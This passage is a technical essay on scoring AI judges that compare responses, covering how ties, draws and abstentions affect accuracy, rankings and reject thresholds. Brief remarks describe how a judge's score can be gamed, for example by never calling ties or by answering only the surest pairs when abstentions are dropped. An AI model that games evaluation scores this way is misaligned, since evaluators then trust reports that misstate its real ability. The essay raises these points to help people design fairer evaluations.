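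A second judge never guesses. It has the same d′, but its cut-off really does favor the first slot, by 0.595. Under forced choice it gets exactly the same scores:

| | Guesses "first" when undecided | Cut-off favors the first slot |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, better response first | 80% right | 80% right |
| Forced choice, better response second | 50% right | 50% right |
| Ties allowed, better response first | 50% right, 30% tied, 20% wrong | 66% right, 23% tied, 10% wrong |
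| Ties allowed, better response second | 50% right, 30% tied, 20% wrong | 34% right, 33% tied, 34% wrong |

Only the version with ties shows which judge has a real preference. The distinction matters because a tie option removes the first judge's apparent preference but not the second judge's real one.

Guessing evenly also introduces an error. The first judge would then be right on 65% of pairs in both orders. Its c would correctly be zero, but its d′ would be 0.545, about 8% too low, because random guesses would dilute its informed verdicts. Fechner's half credit has the same effect.

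An experiment on eyesight shows why the third answer can matter. In 2015, García-Pérez and Peli tested whether people saw objects as larger with one eye than with the other. Observers compared two semicircles, one shown to each eye, and could answer "equal". García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana describe two of these observers. Neither saw a meaningful difference between the eyes, but one needed more evidence to choose one side than the other. If the observers had been forced to choose a side, the usual analysis would have mixed that habit, and any bias in guessing, into the measurement.

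To compare the answer formats, García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana also simulated observers with 2,000 sets of parameters, using 40 trials at each of 11 stimulus levels in each order. Data with three answers gave more accurate estimates than forced choices. Forced-choice estimates of the two cut-offs were especially poor, because many combinations of cut-offs and guessing habits fitted the data equally well. The simulated observers obeyed the indecision model, so the result shows how much the third answer helps if the model is right, but not whether the model is right.

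There is some evidence against the indecision model. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* compares it with ordinary signal detection theory on 19 sets of human results that showed a significant decisional bias. The ordinary model did better on 18 of them, and it did better than a simplified indecision model with a centered zone on all 19. The comparison used the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. Both models can fit forced choices about equally well, so the penalty may have decided many of these comparisons. The results give no reason to prefer the indecision model for those observers, but they don't show that the observers were never undecided.

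Guessing can't fully explain position preference in AI judges, because most of the judges that Ai and colleagues tested leaned towards one position even though they could call a tie.

### Recovering d′ and τ from three counts

Sensory scientists, who test whether people can tell foods apart or prefer one to another, continued to use the third answer. *Estimation of the Thurstonian model for the 2-AC protocol* (Bojesen Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff, 2012) describes the 2-AC protocol, a forced choice with an added "no-difference" option. The Thurstonian model is named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Like signal detection theory, it treats each impression as a random draw from a normal distribution.

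The judge picks a response only if the perceived difference is larger than τ. Without a position preference, two equations describe its verdicts:

- P(wrong) = Φ((−τ − d′)/√2)
- P(wrong or tie) = Φ((τ − d′)/√2)

Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts on pairs with a known better response. It is right on 50, calls a tie on 30 and is wrong on 20. The calculation takes four steps:

1. Add up the shares, starting from the wrong end. The judge is wrong on 0.20 of pairs, and wrong or tied on 0.50.
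2. Convert both to standard deviations with the z function, which gives −0.842 and 0.
3. Multiply by √2, which gives −1.190 and 0. These are the values of −τ − d′ and τ − d′.
4. Half the gap between them is τ, or 0.595. Half their sum, with the sign reversed, is d′, also 0.595.

The *R-companion to* that paper, by Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff (2023), does the same calculation in a few lines of code and adds confidence intervals. The counts have to be in the order wrong, tie, right, because reversing them makes d′ negative. Small samples give very little information. With two wrong answers, two ties and six right ones, the companion's estimate of d′ is 0.77, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to 1.86. For the judge with 100 verdicts, the interval is roughly 0.27 to 0.92.

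If the model holds, 100 pairs with ties allowed estimate this judge's d′ as precisely as about 124 pairs in which it must pick a winner. The tie option helps because it separates close calls from confident verdicts.

### The same judge with a higher threshold

Now suppose the evaluator rewrites the instructions and the judge becomes more cautious. Its τ doubles to 1.190, while its d′ stays at 0.595. It would be right on about 34 pairs, tie on 56 and be wrong on 10. The next table shows what three common scoring rules do with that change, and includes two more extreme thresholds:

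| τ | Right | Tie | Wrong | Ties count as wrong | Ties earn half credit | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 0% | 34% | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| 0.595 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% | 65% | 71% |
| 1.190 | 34% | 56% | 10% | 34% | 62% | 77% |
| 2.380 | 10% | 88% | 2% | 10% | 54% | 85% |

The judge tells good responses from bad equally well in every row. Doubling τ from 0.595 lowers its score by 16 points if ties count as wrong, lowers it by 3 if they earn half credit, and raises it by 5 if the evaluator drops them. A developer who wanted a better score could tell the judge never to call a tie when ties count as wrong, or to call one on all but the most obvious pairs when ties are dropped.

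Half credit is the steadiest of the three, but it underestimates d′ at high thresholds. Converting the half-credit scores into d′ gives 0.545, 0.42 and 0.15 for the last three rows, when each should be 0.595. This matters for judges that call ties on most pairs.

The table also suggests a way to find out what a judge's ties mean, which is to remove the tie option. If the judge detects no difference when it calls a tie, it will have to guess, and its accuracy will equal its half-credit score. If it detects a difference too small to pass its threshold, it can use that difference in a forced choice, and its accuracy will be 66% whatever the threshold was. For the judge with a τ of 2.380, these predictions are 54% and 66%, which a few hundred pairs would be enough to tell apart. The judge that was right on 78.5% of pairs to which it had given equal scores seems to fit the second description.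 But those ties came from a coarse scoring scale, and the judge might have been less accurate on pairs it had called equal in a direct comparison.

### What can distort the threshold

The two equations assume that the judge favors neither slot. If it favors one, pooling the two orders underestimates d′, as it does without ties. The judge whose cut-off favored the first slot would be right on 50% of pairs over both orders, tie on 28% and be wrong on 22%. The recipe would give a d′ of 0.546 instead of 0.595. An evaluator can avoid this by keeping the orders separate and adding a position term, which replaces −τ and τ with two cut-offs that can be different distances from zero.

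Different judges' thresholds are hard to compare because τ is measured in units of each judge's own noise. If two responses were equal in quality, tie rates of 3% and 91% would correspond to thresholds of 0.05 and 2.4. The judge with the higher threshold might need a larger difference to pick a winner, or it might be less noisy, since halving a judge's noise doubles both its τ and its d′. An evaluator who lowers the temperature and sees more ties therefore can't conclude that the judge now needs a larger difference.

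*A Thurstonian Model and Statistical Inference for the 2-Alternative Choice Test* (Bi, Lee and O'Mahony, 2015) estimates response bias by mixing ordinary pairs with "placebo pairs", which have no real difference. With a τ of 0.595, a judge should call a tie on 33% of placebo pairs and choose each slot on about 34%. An uneven split between the slots would reveal a position preference. A language model can call a tie simply because two texts are identical, so two paraphrases of one response would probably make a better placebo.

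The model is also a form of ordered probit regression, so an evaluator can use standard statistical software to test whether two groups of verdicts share a threshold. Christensen and colleagues illustrate this with invented results for 100 women (60 right, 20 ties, 20 wrong) and 100 men (70, 20 and 10). The data are compatible with a shared τ of 0.467, which gives a d′ of 0.79 for women and 1.24 for men. Even that difference falls just short of conventional significance (p = 0.066), so 100 pairs per judge may be too few to detect a similar difference between two AI judges.

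### Ties in rankings

A ranking of many AI systems needs a tie term too. The Bradley–Terry model has none. If system i has strength λᵢ and system j has strength λⱼ, it gives i a λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ) chance of winning. Rao and Kupper published an extension in 1967 and Davidson another in 1970, each with a parameter ν that controls how common ties are. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, set out both:

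| | Probability that i beats j | Probability of a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper | λᵢ / (λᵢ + νλⱼ) | (ν² − 1)λᵢλⱼ / [(λᵢ + νλⱼ)(λⱼ + νλᵢ)] |
| Davidson | λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ + 2ν√(λᵢλⱼ)) | 2ν√(λᵢλⱼ) / (λᵢ + λⱼ + 2ν√(λᵢλⱼ)) |

The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models both reduce to Bradley–Terry when ties are impossible, which happens at ν = 1 for Rao–Kupper and ν = 0 for Davidson. In both models, ties become rarer as the strengths of the two items move apart.

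Rao and Kupper reasoned that a judge may not notice a small difference, so they added a threshold equal to the logarithm of ν. Their model is the ranking counterpart of the 2-AC model, with logistic instead of normal noise. They criticized models without ties for "not making full use of the information contained in the no-preference class".

Davidson started from the principle that, among verdicts that name a winner, the odds of i beating j should be λᵢ to λⱼ, however common ties are. Davidson made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. The Rao–Kupper model violates the principle, because a higher threshold removes a larger share of the weaker system's wins than of the stronger system's.

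Rao–Kupper and Davidson can both exactly fit the judge with 50 right verdicts, 30 ties and 20 wrong ones. Rao–Kupper does so if the better response is twice as strong as the worse one and ν is 2. The chance of a right verdict is then 2/(2 + 2), or 50%, and the chance of a wrong one is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Davidson needs a strength ratio of 2.5 and a ν of 0.47. Their predictions differ if the judge becomes more reluctant to choose, which raises ν but leaves the strength ratios unchanged. If ties rise to 56%, Rao–Kupper predicts that 75% of the remaining verdicts will be right, while Davidson predicts 71%, the same share as when 30% were ties.

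Dropping ties is therefore harmless if Davidson's model describes the judge, but inflates the judge's accuracy if Rao and Kupper's does. An evaluator could test which model fits by changing the instructions so that the judge declares more ties. The two predictions differ by only 4 points, however, so the test would need well over a thousand pairs.

Published values of ν also need care. Ai and colleagues use Davidson's model without the factor of 2, so their ν is twice as large as Chen and colleagues' for the same judge. Ai and colleagues also add an order term, which multiplies the strength of whichever response comes first. When Chen and colleagues train models on tied pairs, they assume that equally good responses tie half the time, which sets ν to 3 for Rao–Kupper and 1 for Davidson. That assumption would be badly wrong for a judge that almost never or almost always calls a tie.

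### What a draw in an arena means

Voters on public arenas such as Chatbot Arena can call a draw instead of picking a winner. Most arena rankings treat a draw as evidence that the two models are about equally good. In the Elo system, for example, a win scores 1 and a draw 0.5, and a model rated 200 points above its opponent has an expected score of 0.76. A draw therefore lowers that model's rating by about a quarter of the maximum adjustment per vote.

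Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested whether this makes sense. They used three sets of human votes, covering text chat (106,000 comparisons), search (24,000) and questions about images (30,000). Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were draws. They went through the votes in order, using the current ratings to predict each result, draws included, before updating the ratings. They ran each of four rating systems twice, once updating the ratings after every vote and once skipping the update after draws.

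Ignoring draws improved the predictions. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo and between 0.5% and 1.1% for the other three systems. On the search votes, Elo's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Omitting the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come from using less data. The better predictions of wins also didn't come at the expense of predicting draws, because ignoring draws did better at every tested trade-off between the two.

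Tang and colleagues then looked for what does predict draws. They had GPT-4.1 score 3,000 questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on questions that scored 0 for difficulty and 1.35 times as likely on those that scored 0 for subjectivity. If draws normally made up 35% of votes, they would make up 48% on the easiest questions. Most other scores made no significant difference. The gap between the two models' ratings also had little effect, with draws only 4% to 11% less likely even in the tenth of comparisons with the widest gaps.

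Tang and colleagues conclude that draws are better evidence about the question than about the models. That fits the threshold models. If a question is easy, a strong model and a weaker one may both answer it correctly, and a voter is right to call the responses a draw. The mistake is to treat equal responses as evidence of equal models. A good ranking method would assign draws a higher probability on easy questions, for example by giving each kind of question its own ν, so that those draws have little effect on the ratings.

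The case for ignoring draws altogether is weaker because the improvement in prediction was small and a single model rated difficulty. The votes also came from people, and an AI judge's ties may have other causes, such as the contradictory verdicts that produced nearly all of Han and Kim's recorded ties.

### When the gold label is a tie

In every pair so far, one response was better, so a tie was at best a missed chance to identify it. When the gold label is itself a tie, a judge that picks a winner is wrong. Machine translation researchers have studied this case closely because people often rate two good translations as equal.

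*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) tested automatic translation metrics against experts' error counts. On English-to-German translations, the experts' scores tied on 53% of pairs, mostly because neither translation contained an error. The field's yearly competition had ranked metrics by versions of Kendall's rank correlation, which compares how two sets of scores order every pair. None of these versions gave credit for correctly predicting a tie.

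Their example has six translations with expert scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric reproduces the four-way tie but swaps the last two translations, so it is wrong about one pair out of 15. Another gives all six translations different scores and is wrong only about the six pairs that the experts scored as equal. Three versions of the correlation that the competition used between 2010 and 2020 gave the first metric 0.78 and the second a perfect 1.0.

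The rules could also be exploited. The version of the correlation used in 2021 and 2022 was undefined when a metric gave every translation of a sentence the same score, and the organizers left such sentences out of the average, much like dropping a judge's ties. Rounding a metric's scores into a few wide bands produced ties on the hard sentences, which removed them from the average and raised the metric's correlation by a large margin. The metric MaTESe scored 0.281 on 773 sentences, ahead of Metric-X's 0.270 on 1,133, but Metric-X scored 0.296 on the same 773 sentences.

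Deutsch and colleagues propose a simpler rule that scores a metric by the share of all pairs on which it either picks the right winner or correctly calls a tie. In the example, the first metric gets 93% and the second 60%. The researchers also propose tie calibration, because many metrics output long decimals and almost never tie. This method treats two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold ε, and searches for the ε that gives each metric its highest accuracy.

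The rule changed the rankings considerably. A metric based on GPT-4 ranked first under the competition's newest correlation, fifteenth under an older one and sixth under calibrated accuracy. The results also need a baseline for comparison, because on English-to-German the best metric scored 60.5% and a dummy metric that called every pair a tie scored 53.4%.

A pairwise judge faces the same problem. The next table uses the judge with a d′ of 0.595 on pairs with a real difference, and assumes that it perceives no average difference on pairs that people call equal. Its accuracy is the share of pairs on which it matches the gold label, whether that is a winner or a tie:

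| τ | 20% of gold labels are ties | 50% of gold labels are ties |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 33% |
| 0.595 | 47% | 41% |
| 1.190 | 39% | 47% |
| 2.380 | 26% | 51% |
| Calls a tie on every pair | 20% | 50% |

The best threshold for calling a tie depends on the test set as well as the judge. The judge scores highest by never calling a tie when the test set has few gold ties, and by almost always calling one when it has many. In the second case, it barely beats a judge that ignores the responses.

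Deutsch and colleagues found the same dependence in real data. For the metric BLEURT-20, a threshold chosen on one year's English-to-German data worked almost as well on the other year's. The threshold didn't transfer between years for Chinese-to-English, probably because ties rose from 23% of pairs in 2021 to 41% in 2022. They defend choosing ε on the test data itself as a fair way to compare metrics, though they acknowledge that they can't prove it is. Someone who wants to know how a judge will perform in use should instead choose the threshold on separate pairs with a similar share of ties.

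Ai and colleagues score AI judges in the same way, by whether they match a human verdict of A, B or tie, but they don't calibrate the judges' ties. This tests the judge's actual behavior, including its tendency to call ties. However, a judge can score badly because its threshold for calling a tie differs from people's, even if it detects the same differences. Deutsch and colleagues recommend breaking accuracy down into precision and recall to reveal this. For ties, precision is the share of the metric's ties that people also called ties, and recall is the share of people's ties that the metric also called ties. They calculate similar figures for pairs with a winner.

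### Ties that don't carry over

Suppose three responses have scores of 1, 2 and 3, and the judge calls a tie when two scores differ by 1 or less. It will tie the first response with the second and the second with the third, yet prefer the third to the first. Deutsch and colleagues list this as a limitation of their threshold, because no single ranking fits all three verdicts.

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) count such cases as inconsistencies, along with cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They found that ties caused most of the inconsistencies. To reduce them, they add up the judge's probabilities for a win, a tie and a loss across both orders of the answers, then choose the outcome with the highest total. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, this cut the inconsistency rate from 15.2% to 4.4%.

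Part of that improvement may come from the choice of baseline, which recorded every contradictory pair of verdicts as a tie. Even a judge with a perfectly steady threshold would produce ties that don't carry over. It might tie A with B and B with C but prefer A to C, just as a person may be unable to tell neighboring shades of gray apart but still tell the first from the last. A cycle of definite preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, is better evidence of a fault. An evaluator who uses consistency to choose between judges should count these cycles separately from ties that don't carry over, or the test will favor judges that never call a tie.

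## Scoring abstentions: payoffs, thresholds and coverage

An abstention, unlike a tie, makes no claim about the responses. It can't be right or wrong, so the evaluator has to decide what score to give it. That score determines when abstaining is the judge's best option.

### When abstaining pays

Suppose a correct verdict scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention s. If the judge assigns probability p to its preferred response being better, its expected score for a verdict is p. A judge that maximizes its expected score therefore abstains when p is below s.

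When a judge chooses between two responses, p never falls below 0.5, because it would switch to the other response if it thought that one was more likely to be right. An s of 0.5 or less therefore gives the judge no reason to abstain. On open-ended questions, p can be much lower. A model that guesses someone's birthday at random is right about once in 365 attempts, so it would do better to abstain even if an abstention earned only 0.01.

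Some evaluators deduct points for errors instead. If a correct verdict scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong verdict −λ, a verdict with probability p of being correct scores p − λ(1 − p) on average. This is positive when p is above λ/(1 + λ), so abstaining can raise the expected score only if λ exceeds 1. The penalty and credit schemes are equivalent, because adding λ to all three payoffs and dividing by 1 + λ gives 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one and λ/(1 + λ) for an abstention. A penalty of 3 is therefore equivalent to a credit of 0.75, and a penalty of 9 to a credit of 0.9.

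Many evaluators simply drop abstentions and report accuracy on the rest. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs and knows how reliable it is on each kind. It is right on 95% of 40 clear pairs, 80% of 30 harder pairs and 55% of 30 close ones. The table shows its average score out of 100 under four rules:

| Pairs the judge answers | Abstention earns 0 | Abstention earns 0.5 | Abstention earns 0.75 | Abstentions dropped |
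|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 78.5 | 78.5 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| Clear and harder pairs (70) | 62 | 77 | 84.5 | 88.6 |
| Clear pairs only (40) | 38 | 68 | 83 | 95 |

The judge scores best by answering every pair if an abstention earns 0 or 0.5, and by skipping only the close pairs if it earns 0.75. If the evaluator leaves abstentions out of the score, the judge gains by skipping any pair on which its confidence is below its average for the pairs it still answers. Each skip raises that average, so the judge gains by skipping more pairs until only the surest remain, and a judge that answered a single obvious pair could score 100%.

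### Chow's reject rule

Engineers faced this choice early, with machines that read printed characters and could reject unclear ones. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for rejecting cases and how the error rate depends on the share rejected. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) states Chow's rule for two classes. The system rejects a case if the more probable class has a probability below a chosen threshold t, where t is at least one half.

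The relative costs of an error and a rejection determine t. If an error costs E and a rejection costs R, rejecting is cheaper when (1 − p)E > R, or equivalently when p < 1 − R/E. If acting on a wrong verdict costs $10 and a human check costs $2, the judge should abstain below 80% confidence. If the check costs $5 or more, the judge should never abstain.

That calculation assumes the human is always right. In general, s is the value of whatever happens to the pair next. Suppose a fallback judge is right on 85% of the pairs it receives, and its fee is worth 0.05 of a correct verdict. Then s is 0.80.

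Passing pairs to another AI model may gain little, though. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested cascades in which a cheap model called Jev kept its most confident verdicts and a language model judged the rest. With vendors' lower-priced models as the fallback, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. On a sample of Jev's most confident errors, the language models repeated its answer in 96% of their verdicts, when about 50% would be expected if their errors were independent. A cascade keeps those errors because Jev is confident about them, and the fallback would rarely have corrected them.

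Chow's rule also limits how often a well-calibrated judge abstains. The judge has more than a 1 − t chance of error on every pair it abstains on, so the share of those pairs can't exceed its overall error rate divided by 1 − t, as Hellman and Raviv show. A calibrated judge that would be right on 90% of all pairs abstains on at most 40% of them if its threshold is 75%.

The rule is optimal only if the estimated probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that errors in these estimates can make Chow's tradeoff worse than necessary, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds suit a pairwise judge with a position preference, such as judge B from the earlier comparison of scoring rules. If each slot holds the better response equally often, B's verdicts for the first slot are right 63% of the time and those for the second 93% of the time. An evaluator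 who needed 90% accuracy could keep only the verdicts for the second slot, which make up 23.5% of the total.

### Penalties for guessing in exams

Examiners often deduct marks for wrong answers to discourage guessing. Under formula scoring, the deduction is just large enough that a random guess earns the same on average as a blank. With k options, the deduction is 1/(k − 1) marks, or one full mark when there are two. This corresponds to λ = 1, where a pairwise judge still has no reason to abstain.

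*A Logical Analysis of Guessing* (Massengill and Shuford, 1966) derives test-taking strategies for six scoring procedures. *To Guess or Not to Guess* (Budescu and Bar-Hillel, 1993) shows that under formula scoring, a rational person who wants the highest expected score never does better by leaving a question blank. It also explains that real test takers may not follow that strategy because some misjudge how likely they are to be right and some have other goals, such as avoiding the risk of a low mark.

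Suppose two people each have a 60% chance of answering each of 100 two-option questions correctly. With a 1-mark deduction per wrong answer, one who answers them all scores 20 on average, while one who leaves them all blank to avoid risk scores 0, even though they know the same amount. Larger deductions penalize overconfidence. With a 3-mark deduction, someone who is right 60% of the time but expects to be right 80% of the time would expect to gain 20 marks by answering every question, but would lose 60 on average.

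For these reasons, Budescu and Bar-Hillel preferred number-right scoring, which counts correct answers and deducts nothing. It encourages everyone to answer, so differences in caution and self-knowledge affect the score less.

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to decide, before attempting a question, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. The models tended to overestimate their ability, and prompting alone didn't produce reliable decisions. After training on a stronger model's explanations, Qwen3 4B chose to attempt 82.4% of math questions, close to the 81.8% that it could solve. But only 79.0% of its decisions were right, fewer than if it had attempted every question. A sensible abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that a model abstains on the right cases.

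The wording of a scoring rule may matter too. *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests* examines how framing affects people's tendency to guess, using experiments in which participants said how certain they would need to be before answering. An AI judge might likewise abstain at different rates under a prompt that awards 0.75 points for an abstention and one that deducts 3 points for an error, though both rules reward the same behavior. Evaluators should use the same wording for every judge they compare.

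Instead of offering an abstain option, an evaluator can ask the judge for a probability. *Experiential Learning and Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2009) describes exams in which students assign a probability to each answer and do best by reporting what they believe. For example, a judge that assigns probability q to its choice could earn 1 − (1 − q)² if it is right and 1 − q² if it is wrong. Its average score is highest when q equals p, the probability that its choice is right. The evaluator can then apply any abstention threshold without rerunning the judge.

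### Binary grading and "I don't know"

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that language models keep inventing facts partly because benchmarks reward guessing. Under binary grading, a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, so abstaining never maximizes the expected score, however unlikely the model's best guess is to be correct. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument and extends it to reward models.

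Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target t to the instructions of existing benchmarks and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. Answering then raises the expected score only if the model is more than t confident. This is the penalty λ from above, written in terms of the threshold. At t = 0.75 the deduction is 3, although Kalai and colleagues print 2. They want the instructions to state the target because otherwise a cautious model might be best under one threshold and a bold model under another. For a pairwise judge, any target of 50% or lower has no effect.

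Budescu and Bar-Hillel's case for number-right scoring also applies to this proposal. Stating the target specifies how cautious a model should be, but a model with poorly calibrated confidence will still lose points for that as well as for gaps in its knowledge. This is a flaw if the evaluator wants to measure whether a judge can tell responses apart, in which case the judge should have to answer every pair. But an evaluator who will act on the verdicts should penalize misplaced confidence, because acting on a wrong verdict does harm.

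Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme treats all errors as equally serious. In pairwise judging, it would deduct as much for choosing a slightly worse response as for choosing a dangerous one.

### Coverage and selective accuracy

Any single score gives abstentions a value, even if the evaluator never chose one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that overall accuracy counts an abstention as an error, while the share of all questions answered wrongly counts it the same as a correct answer. Subtracting the second measure from the first puts an abstention halfway between a correct answer and a wrong one. A model can lower its share of wrong answers just by withholding answers at random.

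Zhang and colleagues compare a model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and a model that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first answers 0.05% of all questions wrongly and 4.95% correctly, while the second answers 8% wrongly and 72% correctly. We can't tell from these figures which model is better at deciding when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

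Zhang and colleagues therefore report coverage, the share of cases the model answers, and risk, the error rate on those cases (one minus selective accuracy). If the model gives a confidence with each answer, lowering the confidence threshold for answering raises coverage and usually risk. Plotting risk against coverage as the threshold changes gives a risk–coverage curve. A judge that answers or abstains without giving a confidence has only a single point on that plot.

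Here are two invented judges, each tested on 100 pairs at three thresholds:

| Coverage | Judge X: right, wrong | Judge X: selective accuracy | Judge Y: right, wrong | Judge Y: selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57, 3 | 95% | 55, 5 | 92% |
| 90% | 75, 15 | 83% | 79, 11 | 88% |
| 100% | 80, 20 | 80% | 84, 16 | 84% |

The curves cross, so neither judge is better at every coverage level. If human reviewers can handle 40 of the 100 pairs, X is the better choice because it makes three errors on the other 60, while Y makes five. If they can handle only 10, Y is better.

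When coverage isn't fixed, the penalty for an error can determine whether X or Y scores higher. With a penalty of λ per error, X scores 57 − 3λ at 60% coverage and Y scores 79 − 11λ at 90%, so Y is ahead if λ is below 2.75 and X is ahead if it is higher. Comparing only their selective accuracies at those coverages, 95% for X and 88% for Y, would miss this dependence on λ.

Researchers often summarize the risk-coverage curve by the area under it, which averages risk over all coverages. This average gives a coverage of 5% as much weight as one of 90%, though a particular user may care about only one of them.

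At a fixed coverage, Zhang and colleagues separate how well a model answers from how well it chooses what to withhold. X is less accurate than Y when both answer everything, but more accurate at 60% coverage, because 17 of the 40 verdicts it withholds would have been wrong, compared with 11 of Y's 40. An evaluator might improve Y's accuracy at that coverage by using a better measure of its confidence, without changing any of its verdicts.

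### How SCOPE chooses a threshold

Because a judge's confidence can depend on the order of the responses, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, combine both orders into one measure of uncertainty and then set a threshold with a guaranteed limit on errors. The method has four steps:

1. Show the judge the pair in both orders and read the probability that it gives response A each time.
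2. Average the two probabilities to get p̄. The verdict is A if p̄ is above 0.5 and B if it is below.
3. Calculate the entropy, −[p̄ ln p̄ + (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄)]. It is zero when p̄ is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when p̄ is 0.5.
4. Accept the verdict if the entropy is at or below a threshold, and abstain otherwise.

If a judge gives A probabilities of 0.95 and 0.93 in the two orders, the average is 0.94 and the entropy is 0.23. If it gives 0.9 and 0.4, the average is 0.65 and the entropy is also 0.65. A judge that gave A a probability of 0.65 in both orders would get the same entropy, so the measure doesn't distinguish a flip from a steady but weak preference.

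To set the threshold, the evaluator needs a calibration set of pairs with human labels and a maximum error rate, α. SCOPE picks the loosest threshold for which the number of errors plus 1 is at most α times the number of accepted pairs. Suppose α is 10%. One threshold accepts 300 calibration pairs with 27 errors, and a looser one accepts 400 with 44. The limits are 29 and 39 errors, so SCOPE rejects the looser threshold. Adding 1 leaves room for an error on the next, unseen pair. It also means that a threshold must accept at least 10 calibration pairs to qualify at this α, even if the judge makes no errors. If no threshold qualifies, the judge abstains on everything.

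The guarantee is that the expected number of accepted errors, divided by the expected number of accepted verdicts, is at most α. Both expectations are averages over random draws of calibration and test pairs, so the error rate in a particular run can exceed α. It can also exceed α on some kinds of pair. If 80% of accepted pairs are easy, with a 5% error rate, and 20% are hard, with a 30% error rate, the overall rate is still 10%.

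The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, which means roughly that the calibration pairs and the new pairs are random draws from the same pool. Badshah and colleagues warn that a change of benchmark or prompt can weaken the guarantee. Using the judge on responses from a new model, which is a common reason for having a judge, could also weaken it.

Badshah and colleagues tested four open models on 2,000 pairs from each of three benchmarks, using half for calibration and half for testing, and repeated the random split 1,000 times. With no abstentions, the judges were wrong on 12% to 27% of pairs. With α at 10%, the average error rate on accepted pairs was between 9.7% and 9.9% in every case. Coverage varied much more:

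| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.6% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 50.4% | 89.2% | 46.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 50.2% | 98.3% | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.3% | 93.5% | 58.3% |

Stricter limits greatly reduce coverage. At an α of 5%, Llama 3.1 70B kept only 7.2% of its MT-Bench verdicts and Qwen 2.5 7B only 1.8%.

SCOPE accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as a simpler method that chose the threshold from the raw error rate on the calibration set. The extra coverage probably comes from SCOPE's two-order measure, since the simpler method used the judge's confidence in a single order. Subtracting 1 from the error limit can't explain the increase, because it can only make a threshold stricter.

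The guarantee doesn't cover pairs without a better response, because Badshah and colleagues removed all pairs that people had called ties. SCOPE also needs token probabilities, which many providers don't expose. Asking these judges to state their confidence didn't work as a substitute. Badshah and colleagues measured the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It was between 0.45 and 0.50 for stated confidence, no better than a coin toss, and between 0.69 and 0.82 for the two-order measure.

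### How often judges abstain

SCOPE abstains on the judge's behalf, but judges that decide for themselves may hardly ever abstain. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, five judges rated submissions against individual criteria and could answer that a criterion was impossible to assess or didn't apply. Across 3,414 ratings on graded scales, each judge abstained 12 to 36 times, at most about 1% of the total. On 1,225 yes-or-no ratings, none chose "cannot assess".

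These low rates partly reflect the instructions. The language models were not to abstain if they were uncertain but had some evidence, and "cannot assess" was defined as an option for rare use. Even so, abstentions flagged few errors. On 1,548 essay ratings, the five judges abstained only once in total, although each matched the human label on less than half of the ratings.

Most of the abstentions came from one criterion, which asked whether a chatbot had recovered from its errors. Judges abstained on 11 to 20 of the 25 dialogues. Human raters answered "N/A" in 23% of their ratings, usually noting that the chatbot had made no error. Jev abstained on all seven dialogues where at least two people had answered "N/A", but on only three of the ten where nobody had. It seems to have abstained because the question didn't apply, not because it was unsure of the answer. It rated the remaining eight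 dialogues incorrectly.

Other studies also found judges that rarely abstained or did so at the wrong times. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians abstained more often on harder questions, as instructed, but the pattern among AI raters varied by model. According to the study, nothing prompts a physician to review a label that is definite but wrong. In *MM-JudgeBias*, the two judges that often abstained were still unreliable on the samples they scored. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline questions they shouldn't answer, found that larger and more accurate models weren't consistently better at it.

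### Should a flip become an abstention?

If judges rarely abstain, an evaluator could abstain on their behalf whenever the two orders produce different winners. When the evaluator has only the two conflicting verdicts, picking either response gives a 50% chance of being right, so Chow's rule supports abstaining whenever s is above 0.5.

When a judge's verdict flips with the order of the responses, its average probabilities across both orders may still favor one response. In Badshah and colleagues' tests, a confidence measure based on both orders separated right verdicts from wrong ones better than agreement between the orders did, for every judge on every benchmark. Even the judge's confidence in a single order did at least as well as agreement. An evaluator who can read token probabilities should therefore set a threshold on the average rather than treat every flip as an abstention.

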